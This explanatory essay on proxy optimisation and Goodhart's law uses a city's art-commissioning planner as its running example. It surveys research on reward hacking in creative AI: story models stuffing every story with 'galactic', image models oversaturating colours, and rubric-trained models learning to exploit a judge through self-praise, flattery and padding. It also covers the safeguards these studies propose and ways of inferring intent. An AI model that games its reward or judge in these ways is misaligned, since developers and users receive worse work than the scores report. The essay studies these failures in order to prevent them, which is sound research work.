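The location of the peak depends on the square root. If value rose in direct proportion to the money spent on making a work, the total would be 1000 − 10n, and every additional work would lower it. The four commissions would then easily beat the fifty works. A councillor can therefore prefer the four commissions without making an arithmetic mistake, if she believes that a large budget does more for a sculpture than the square root allows. Under either formula the hundred panels are worth nothing, so the council can reject them without deciding which formula is right.

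### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and would like more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the others, and the robot increases the proxy as far as the resources allow. If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

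To prove this, suppose an ignored attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum. In the city, the ignored attribute is the total spent on making the works, m. The value formula equals √(n × m), and the budget limits 10n + m to 1000. As long as the planner has 10,000 euros left for making art, it can install another panel instead.

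The theorem applies only when the attributes compete. If the council also cared about the colour of the works, and every colour cost the same, the planner would have no reason to favour either an ugly colour or a good one.

Driving the ignored attributes to their minimum is not always disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a second result. They assume, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if the ignored attributes can fall low enough, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimises only the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with every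 other pair.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first result but thinks the second explains the harm poorly. One of his examples has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with x + y as the true utility and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 as the limit on resources. Neither good can fall below zero. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 units of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The second theorem shows only that things would get worse if beauty could fall far enough, which it can't here. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. The city is such a case, since the value of its art can't fall below zero, yet the planner still ruins the commission.

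He proposes two simpler conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible states all keep some feature that the proxy ignores above its minimum, so maximising the proxy always misses the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and any state that minimises it would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

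The city meets the first condition because its best plan spends half the budget on making the works. Whether it meets the second depends on its starting point. If it would otherwise have bought ten works in its usual way, using the planner reduces the value from 95 to 0. If it had no public art and no other plans, the city wastes a million euros on the panels, but no one loses any art.

Neth's conditions also suit art better because they require less precision about value. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and Minimal Balance requires only an idea of which outcomes are best. A council can say it prefers four bronzes to a hundred panels without saying by how much.

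Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, concern the long run, and neither paper shows how quickly the harm occurs. Neth concludes that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. That is less reassuring for an AI planner than for a committee that meets once a month, because the planner might go from ten works to a hundred in a single draft.

### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

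Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a developer's formal objective never fully captures what the developer wants, and that training never satisfies even that objective exactly, because data, computing power and the model itself are limited. They then ask how strong optimisation affects the resulting gap.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among the candidates with the highest scores. The answer depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless, and in the strong form it does harm. For example, a jury whose marks are rarely off by more than a point will usually put good designs at the top. An online poll can be off by 20,000 votes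 because one celebrity shared a link, so the designs at the top may mostly be those that celebrities shared.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know which case they are in, since they would have to write down the true goal to measure the gap between it and the stated objective. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in the many directions the objective doesn't constrain. As nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

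The argument is weakest where it moves from not knowing to expecting harm. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same mechanisms but cautions that they don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the target. The effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

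The city's council also knows more than a developer of general-purpose AI. It can't say whether residents would be happiest with 20 works or 50, but it can see from a price list that 100 works would leave no money for making them. The council also loses relatively little by stopping early. Under the invented formula, stopping at 25 works gives up about 13% of the greatest possible value, while going on to 100 loses all of it. Developers of general-purpose AI could lose far more by stopping training early, because they would have to give up capabilities that they or their customers want. The case for a limit is therefore easier to accept for a plan than for a whole technology.

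### Adding the missing variables to the measure

When people know what their measure leaves out, can measure it and know how it trades off against the rest, they can fix the problem by choosing a better measure. If the council cares about how much money goes into the art, it should count that too. A planner told to maximise √(n × m) would propose 50 works, and on the assumptions of the example nobody could improve on that.

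Knowing the right variables is not enough, though. Suppose the council gives one point for each work and w points for every thousand euros spent on making. The score is then

n + w × (1000 − 10n) = 1000w + n × (1 − 10w)

This is a straight line in n, so its maximum is always at one end. If w is below 0.1, the planner buys a hundred panels as before. If w is above 0.1, it buys as few works as it can, which means a single sculpture that costs 990,000 euros to make and is worth about 31 to residents. No weight leads it to choose 50 works, because a weighted sum misses the point that money and number are each worth more in the presence of the other. (At exactly 0.1, every plan gets the same score.)

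Weighting a new variable causes a different problem when the variable is only a means to the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal. The goal gives a very large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. A council might likewise give a few points for each consultation meeting, since meetings help it find out what neighbours want. A planner could then keep holding meetings indefinitely instead of acting on what the neighbours said.

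The reply is weakest where nobody can list the relevant features beforehand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result implies that adding a variable protects only that variable. The planner will improve whatever the council has listed by cutting anything unlisted that competes with it. After the council adds the money spent on making, the planner might spend less on foundations. Neth makes the same point about using several proxies at once, which can help but may still miss important features that nobody can measure.

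In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They show that, under their conditions, the objective would need to contain a prohibitively large number of bits of information about the designer's preferences for the agent to be safe. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. Similarly, the city's planner would have served residents perfectly if it had run out of ideas at 50 works. But their theorem concerns an agent able to rearrange the world, and a council that wants a few sensible limits on a plan needs far less information.

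In creative work, the list of requirements stays incomplete partly because past failures may not show what will go wrong next. Engineers designing a bridge can draw on records of bridges that fell down. A council commissioning a sculpture can specify durability and cost, but it may discover what is wrong with the sculpture only on seeing it, and the next one may be wrong in a new way. A requirement such as "not boring" is also hard to turn into something anyone can check. If the council replaced it with a list of colours and materials, it would soon see boring works that satisfied the list.

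### Examining a measure before using it

A council can still learn a lot about a measure by working out on paper how to abuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions that it will guide. Records of past commissions don't provide such a test, because the people who made them were not trying to maximise the number of artworks.

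The council should first find the easiest way to get the highest score. It should then ask who would object to the result, add a limit or stopping point that answers the objection, and look for the easiest way again. If the order is for as many works as possible, the first three rounds might go like this.

| Cheapest way to a high score | Who would object | What the council adds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 panels of stock pictures | Residents, who get nothing worth stopping at | At least 10,000 euros goes on making each work |
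| One metal duck, cast 50 times | Local artists, and anyone who meets the third duck | Copies count once, unless the judges accept them as a series |
| 50 different works in one park, where access is easy | Every other district | Works beyond the fifth in any district don't count |

The first limit has most of the effect, and the council doesn't need to set it precisely. Under the invented formula, with any minimum between 5,000 and 30,000 euros per work, a planner that maximises the count chooses between 25 and 66 works, and residents get at least 86% of the greatest possible value. A minimum of 240,000 euros would be too strict, because the planner would go back to choosing four works.

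Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model helps explain why limits work. If the robot has to keep every ignored attribute at its present level, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard when the person can't list the attributes, but a minimum budget roughly does this for one attribute.

They also consider a person who can, at regular intervals, change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may destroy things for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can keep improving the outcome by updating the proxy to cover what they care about most at each point. A council could apply this idea by funding ten works, reviewing them, and revising the measure before it pays for more.

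Neth is sceptical about the full version, since a person who could measure how much each feature matters in every situation would hardly need a proxy. His more modest alternative, "chill optimization", is to stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This only requires someone to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard with public art. Paint may take months to peel, and a square may empty because a supermarket has closed rather than because of the art. Pauses between batches therefore have to be long enough for problems such as peeling paint to be noticed.

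The council could ask the planner to look for the easiest way to get a high score, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a proposal. A planner that can compare thousands of plans may find a trick that five councillors would miss in an afternoon. The councillors can reasonably stop looking once neither they nor the planner can find a high-scoring plan that they would refuse to carry out, though this doesn't prove that no such plan exists. If each round produces a new absurd plan and the list of limits keeps growing, the number of works is probably the wrong thing to maximise. The council would then do better to let the judges choose any number up to 50.

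## Training or selecting creative systems on a score

Training a creative AI system requires far more judgments than people can give. In one experiment, a model wrote 512 short stories at each of 200 training steps, and each of the more than 100,000 stories needed a score. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices, train a reward model to predict them, and use the reward model to score the rest. They can also use its scores for selection, by having a system write many drafts and keeping the ones that score highest. In both cases, errors in the scores affect the finished work.

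### How a taste becomes a number

People who choose between two stories or two pictures don't have to score either one. This helps because two people who think a story is equally good may still score it differently, one giving it seven out of ten and the other five.

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response to a prompt x a score r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

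P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The score leaves out much about people's preferences, including how strong they are and the reasons for them. When 73 out of 100 residents prefer a sketch of a heron to a sketch of an arch, the formula puts the heron one point ahead, even if the 73 are almost indifferent and the other 27 hate the heron.

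Reward models also differ in how well they predict human choices. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested four scores for pictures on two collections of human choices, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, predicted the human choice 60% of the time. HPS, a score trained on human preferences, did so 73% of the time, and the best of the four did so 88% of the time. An accuracy of 73% may be good enough for sorting ordinary pictures, but it is less reassuring for a reward, because training makes high-scoring pictures more common whether or not people prefer them.

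In reinforcement learning, as in the example of the planner's four drafts, a response becomes more likely when it scores above the average of its group. Training this way can lead to what Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton called reward model overoptimization when they published scaling laws for it in 2022. Motwani and colleagues summarise the result as the proxy reward rising while the true quality degrades. Researchers still look for those diverging curves to check whether a model is exploiting its reward.

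### The galactic stories

The 100,000 stories come from an experiment that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model that could already follow instructions, on writing prompts from the LitBench dataset. At each training step, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and a LitBench reward model based on people's choices between stories scored them.

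Baldo and colleagues also tested saved copies of the model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 to find out whether the stories were improving. Each copy wrote 96 stories, and an LLM judge marked them from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine criteria describe faults, so the benchmark inverts those marks before converting the average to a score out of 100.

| Training | Best outside score | Outside score at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150 to 200 |
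|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the outside score peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. One story about a galactic empire is fine, but the reward model scores each story separately, so it does not penalise repetition across stories.

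The reasoning that the model writes before each story also became more repetitive, even though the reward model does not score it. The share of reasoning passages that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties that change during training. Every five steps a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent stories with their scores and looks for bad habits in those that scored above their group's average. It describes a habit as a fault that a judge can check in a single story. A smaller model then checks every new story against the current list, and the reward becomes

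r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ × Σ_j h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for story y, h_j is 1 if the story has fault j and 0 otherwise, and the weight λ is 0.5. Suppose one story scores 12 and has three faults, while another for the same prompt scores 11 and has none. With the penalties they get 10.5 and 11, so training now favours the second story. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled story has its fault, but it can come back, as the penalty for excessive length did at step 45.

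The run produced 15 penalties for stories. One was for a malfunction, stray non-English characters in the middle of a sentence. Others describe a recognisable kind of bad story, in which a sheep turns out to be holding a continent together, a villain changes sides after one short speech, or the hero founds a charity that grows into a worldwide movement.

Some of the penalties are more debatable. One is for stories that build a whole society as an allegory for a single emotional lesson, and another is for stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain. Good fables and ballads have done both. Baldo and colleagues explain that a penalized habit need not be a fault in any single response, since a harmless habit can become a problem when it spreads across many. But the judge deducts the half point from every story with the habit, even when it works.

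GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also served as the EQ-Bench judge, so part of the improvement in the outside score may only reflect a better fit to GLM 5.2's standards. For a second task, replies to counselling patients, Baldo and colleagues had two other models mark the same conversations, and both gave higher marks to the version with penalties. The results for stories rest on GLM 5.2's marks alone. People who read for pleasure might rank the two sets of stories differently, though I doubt many would want every story to include a galaxy.

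Baldo and colleagues tried to repair a reward model for counselling by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of the known bad habits and the rejected one showed at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, at 78.6% against 78.5%. Training on it led to the same rise and fall in quality, but the bad habits that emerged were mostly ones the new pairs had not covered.

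### Saturated colours and bent rackets

Equivalent failures are easier to see in pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and compared the results. They used HPS to represent both aesthetic and preference rewards. To reward matching the prompt, they used an object detector, which checks for the things the prompt names, and a model that judges whether the whole picture fits the prompt.

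Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and colours so saturated that the pictures looked unreal. Training on the prompt-matching rewards produced simpler scenes with the object in the middle, which scored lower for aesthetic quality. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, the changes were more moderate, but the colours were still oversaturated.

Structural faults appeared under every reward, including impossibly bent tennis rackets, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. The clean picture scored higher in 108 pairs under HPS, barely better than chance, and in only 84 under a widely used aesthetic score. Because a bent racket is still a racket, the object detector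 understandably gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a model that can process pictures whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no":

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

About 200 labelled pictures were enough for an automatic procedure to improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

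Adding ArtifactReward to training on HPS made pictures more realistic but somewhat less beautiful, at least according to GPT-4o, which scored them on the WISE benchmark. In the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Training on both rewards raised both scores, realism to 0.66 and aesthetics to 0.58. In the smaller version, even HPS alone raised realism, from 0.36 to 0.45, so a model can exploit a flawed reward and still improve, though less than it could have.

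Whether something is an artefact also depends on the intent. A man with a bear's head is a mistake if someone asked for a man and a bear, but could be right for a mural about a local legend. The improved question includes an instruction for the judge to disregard intentional surreal elements, but it concerns only the picture, and the judge often can't tell from the picture alone what someone asked for.

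Model judges gave all these marks, so comparisons by people are valuable. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 expert evaluators compare pictures in pairs and make 12,000 judgements. The researchers trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3 in two ways on PickScore, a reward model based on users' choices between pictures. Ordinary training left the reward model unchanged. Their own method retrained the reward model whenever the generator's pictures began to score higher on average than a set of high-quality reference pictures, which they took as a sign of reward hacking.

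Both methods raised PickScore by nearly the same amount, from 21.70 before training to 22.82 with ordinary training and 22.78 with the new method. But the experts preferred the image quality of the new method's pictures in 70% of comparisons, and they judged that ordinary training had made image quality worse than it was before any training. When the reward was for legible text in the picture, both methods reached 91% accuracy, but the experts preferred the look of the new method's pictures 85.3% of the time.

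Mao and colleagues generated their reference pictures with another system, Qwen-Image, so a picture earned a higher reward for resembling Qwen-Image's work. That may be fine for a developer who wants a polished house style, but it would suit a council less well if it hoped for something unlike any public art it had seen. The evaluators also discussed their criteria and resolved inconsistent verdicts, which probably made them agree more than residents would.

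### Rubrics and how models satisfy the letter of them

A reward model's score doesn't show the criteria behind it, so many developers now write a rubric and use an LLM judge's mark, often between 0 and 1, as the reward. The rubric for the city's planner might include whether each work gives people a reason to stop, whether it suits its site, and whether the plan leaves money for upkeep, all of which a councillor can read and object to.

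Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. The model in training needs only to convince the judge, so it could satisfy the line about giving people a reason to stop if it claims that residents will find the work irresistible. Developers have already reported rubric-trained models that pad their answers, flatter the user and praise their own work.

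In real judges these weaknesses are hard to separate, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones. Their reward added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 × b

The bonus b was 1 if the response had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues tested each one on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus during the run, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

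The delay depended on how strongly the feature was already associated with successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of the feature in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction tasks, the ratio for the rewarded words was 1.09, and the exploitation began around step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and the exploitation began around step 478. A developer who inspected that run at step 400 could have wrongly concluded that the judge could not be exploited through self-praise.

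These models were not trained on stories, but Wang and colleagues tested their writing afterwards. The original model scored 4.5 on a general writing benchmark. Training on health questions with the clean judge reduced this to 4.1, and adding the self-praise bonus reduced it to 3.3, so some of the loss came from the training itself rather than the planted bias.

Motwani and colleagues observed a similar split in fiction without planting anything. When they trained a model on a fixed rubric for stories, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version soon stopped improving. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained fragments of other languages. A person writing a rubric about plot and character might not think to require that stories stay in English. Baldo and colleagues penalised stray characters, which suggests that other kinds of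 score can have the same fault.

Motwani and colleagues trained separate models for 200 steps, each on a single sensible criterion, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

They responded by changing the rubric before that decline set in. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and the newest always gets half the weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them separately. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

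GPT-5.2, rather than the annotators, compared the method with a fixed rubric, and it chose the changing rubric's stories 71.4% of the time. It is unclear which half of the method matters more. On one benchmark, training with paired comparisons alone beat the untrained model 69.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the changing rubric alone and 73.9% for the full method. On another benchmark, the changing rubric alone was rated higher than paired comparisons alone, 1357 to 1195. The full method was rated 1577, so a developer with the resources for both should probably use both.

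### Choosing a safeguard

Early stopping is the simplest safeguard. Stopping Baldo and colleagues' run at its best point would have kept an outside score of 58.9 instead of 54.8. However, the developer has to run an independent check throughout training, and gives up any improvement that a better reward would have allowed. The stopping point can't be copied from another experiment, since Wang and colleagues saw exploitation begin anywhere between step 68 and step 478. Ba and colleagues add that stopping early leaves the cause in place. The equivalent in selection would be for a council with 300 proposals to use a score to discard the weakest 100 and have people read the rest, instead of awarding the commission to the highest-scoring proposal.

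Using several rewards together can limit the damage if they don't share the same weakness, but the rewards can also conflict. When Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two scores for human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Adding the scores up requires weights, and finding good ones takes many compute-intensive trials. Setting a fixed target for the total is also a problem because some prompts allow higher scores than others, so a generator may have to distort a picture to reach a target that is too high for its subject.

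Ba and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each prompt. They generate many pictures and keep each one unless another is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the remaining pictures towards those they kept. If a weak reward starts to spoil the pictures, a monitoring model removes it and training resumes from an earlier saved copy. People preferred the results nearly 80% of the time. However, only 17.1% of the pictures beat the original model's on all four rewards, so even this elaborate method usually involves a trade-off. Reporting that percentage is useful because an average can rise while most pictures get worse on at least one reward.

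Changing the penalties or criteria is the approach with the best evidence for stories. Dynalize finished with a score of 60.5, higher than the reward model alone reached at any point. The method needs a second model to check every story, and it can act only on habits that have already appeared. Paired comparisons also take a lot of work. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons for a single prompt. People can at least inspect a list of penalties. If the council's five judges read it weekly, they could remove the penalty against allegory and keep the one against stray characters.

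Of these safeguards, only human spot checks would have revealed the difference behind Mao and colleagues' two equal scores. Such checks can work with far fewer than 12,000 judgements. If readers compare 50 pairs and prefer the new version in 35, the true preference probably lies between about 57% and 83%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. Detecting a slight improvement takes many more pairs. The choice of judges also matters, since professional annotators cannot stand in for the people who will walk past a sculpture every day.

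People who read the outputs should also compare a batch from early in training with one from late in training. Wang and colleagues tested automatic monitors that examined training one step at a time, and these missed the exploitation in three of six runs. An agent that compared early responses with late ones detected it in all six, and placed its start within about 20 steps on average. A single late story from Baldo and colleagues' run might have passed as decent science fiction, but anyone who read ten in a row would have noticed the galaxies.

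## Inferring the intent from a brief, examples and choices

The city's planner has to work out what the council wants from one sentence, whatever it knows about councils in general, and perhaps a record of what this council bought or turned down before. People work out what others want from this little evidence every day, and researchers have tried to describe how.

### Cooperative speakers

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative and has chosen her words to convey something, so they can work backwards from the words to what she meant. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, summarise his account of cooperative speech as four maxims: be truthful, relevant, informative and clear. Someone who hears that some of the students passed an exam usually concludes that some failed, because a speaker who knew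 that all had passed would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. The speaker can cancel it by adding that all of the students passed.

The city's planner could use Grice's maxims to reach two opposing conclusions about what the council wants. The council wrote "artworks" when it could have written "panels" or "objects", so it presumably wants things that people would recognise as art, and a stock picture barely qualifies. But an informative speaker who cared most about quality would have mentioned it, and the council mentioned only number. The maxims don't settle how much weight each point deserves. Goodman and Frank similarly complain that informal theories of this kind can predict the direction of an inference but not its strength.

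### The rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put numbers on the inference. In their experiment a speaker uses one word, u, to pick out one object, o, from a small set C that both people can see. The listener applies Bayes' rule:

P(o | u, C) = P(u | o, C) × P(o) / Σ P(u | o′, C) × P(o′)

P(o) is the prior, the chance that a speaker would refer to this object at all. P(u | o, C) is the likelihood, the chance that someone who meant the object would choose this word. The sum runs over every object in the set and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the likelihood, the model assumes that speakers prefer specific words:

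P(u | o, C) = (1/|u|) / Σ (1/|u′|)

Here |u| is the number of objects that the word fits, and the sum runs over the words that fit object o.

Suppose the set contains a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so she would say "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square could say "blue" or "square", which each fit two objects, so she would say "blue" half the time. If the prior is the same for every object, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

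Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) derive the second formula from a more general one, in which a speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to exp(α × U). The utility U is the information a word gives to someone who takes it literally, minus the effort of saying it, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the word with the highest utility. When α is 1 and every word takes equal effort, the general formula reduces to the second formula.

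In the experiment, 745 people recruited online each bet on a set of three objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and its average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured the prior, or how likely each object was to be meant before the word was taken into account. The third group heard a known word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with that group's bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed the cases where the model was certain. The prior alone predicted the third group's bets poorly (0.19), so people seem to have combined it with the word they heard, roughly according to Bayes' rule. However, they were choosing among three objects after hearing one word, and a council's order has far more possible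 meanings.

### Working out the city's order

The same calculation works with purposes in place of objects and the council's phrase in place of the word. Suppose the planner considers three possible purposes: the council wants the number for its own sake, works that residents value, or a way to draw visitors. Few councils want a number for its own sake, so the planner gives that purpose a prior of 0.05.

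It then estimates how often a council with each purpose would write "as many as possible". A council that wants a large number of works would nearly always write this. One that wants works residents value might well write it too, because the phrase is short and sounds generous, while an accurate statement of the aim takes time and debate to work out. A council that wants visitors would probably have mentioned them.

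| Purpose | Prior | Chance of writing "as many as possible" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.15 |
| Works residents value | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.74 |
| Drawing visitors | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.11 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.265, gives the posterior probabilities. The phrase is strong evidence that the number is the intended goal and triples the probability that it is, but works that residents value are still about five times as likely to be the goal.

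The answer depends heavily on the prior, so two planners can agree about how councils use words and still disagree about what this council wants. A planner that knew nothing about councils and gave each purpose a prior of one third would put the probability that the council wants the number at 0.67, and would have fairly good reason to file the hundred panels. For the city that lost a hundred panels in a flood, priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would be more sensible, and they raise that probability to 0.83. If the other two purposes keep their ratio, the number becomes the most likely purpose once its prior passes about 0.20.

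The planner may also be unsure what kind of speaker it is dealing with. Goodman and Frank extend the model so that the listener infers the speaker's type s along with the meaning m:

P(m, s | u) ∝ P(u | m, s) × P(s) × P(m)

They use it to explain exaggeration. If a friend complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, she is more likely to be expressing her feelings about the price than stating it, because the figure is so implausible. "As many as possible" could be an exaggeration too. A councillor who says it when opening a festival may be expressing little more than enthusiasm, while a procurement lawyer who writes it into a contract probably means it literally. Who sent the order is therefore evidence about what it means.

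Goodman and Frank acknowledge that the calculations can become impractical as the number of possible meanings and utterances grows. The model also needs a list of possible meanings to start from. If the council wanted the money spent before the end of the financial year, and the planner never thought of that, calculating over the three listed purposes would not reveal it.

### What past choices add

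Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it, reversing the usual task of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour and began by describing every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal.

Usually many reward functions fit the same choices. Suppose the city has bought only bronzes by local sculptors for ten years. A preference for bronze would explain this, but so would a wish to support local sculptors, who all happen to use the same foundry. Either motive would lead to the same purchases until a local artist offers to work in glass.

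*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to assign a probability to each possible reward. A planner can therefore start with the probabilities inferred from the council's sentence and update them using the council's past choices. Suppose the council refused a gift of thirty framed stock prints last year, and that it would refuse such a gift 5% of the time if it wanted numbers, 60% if it wanted works residents value, and 70% if it wanted visitors. The probabilities of these three aims would then change from 0.15, 0.74 and 0.11 to about 0.01, 0.84 and 0.15. The refusal nearly rules out the literal reading of the order, but it hardly helps to tell whether the council wanted works residents value or more visitors.

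A system can sometimes satisfy an intent without identifying it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that may never recover an expert's reward function but still performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by that function. Similarly, a planner could please the council by proposing another local bronze without having inferred why the council would like it, but if the foundry closed, the planner would have to guess what to propose instead.

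### Choices that the person makes in order to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in a robot that only watches people and adopts the reward it infers. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it may learn the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of for the person. A person who makes coffee efficiently also teaches the robot poorly, because they never show it where the spare beans are.

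Inferring intent can be described as a game between a person, who knows the true reward, and a robot, which doesn't. Both are scored by the person's reward, so the robot gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by making it clear. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* explains that the game is called "cooperative" because of this incentive.

In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each item is worth 1.00. Someone working alone would make two staples. But if the person did that here, the robot would conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one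 of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

A council that likes both monuments and small neighbourhood works, but slightly prefers monuments, is in much the same position. If it spends its trial budget on a monument, the planner may spend the whole million on monuments. The council might do better to choose one small work and one larger one for the trial, even if it slightly prefers two larger ones.

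Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching in simulation, with a robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better idea of the reward than demonstrations that only collected as much of it as possible. However, the demonstrator was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, and councillors seldom know how their planner learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that, in practice, nobody could program both sides to follow a common strategy.

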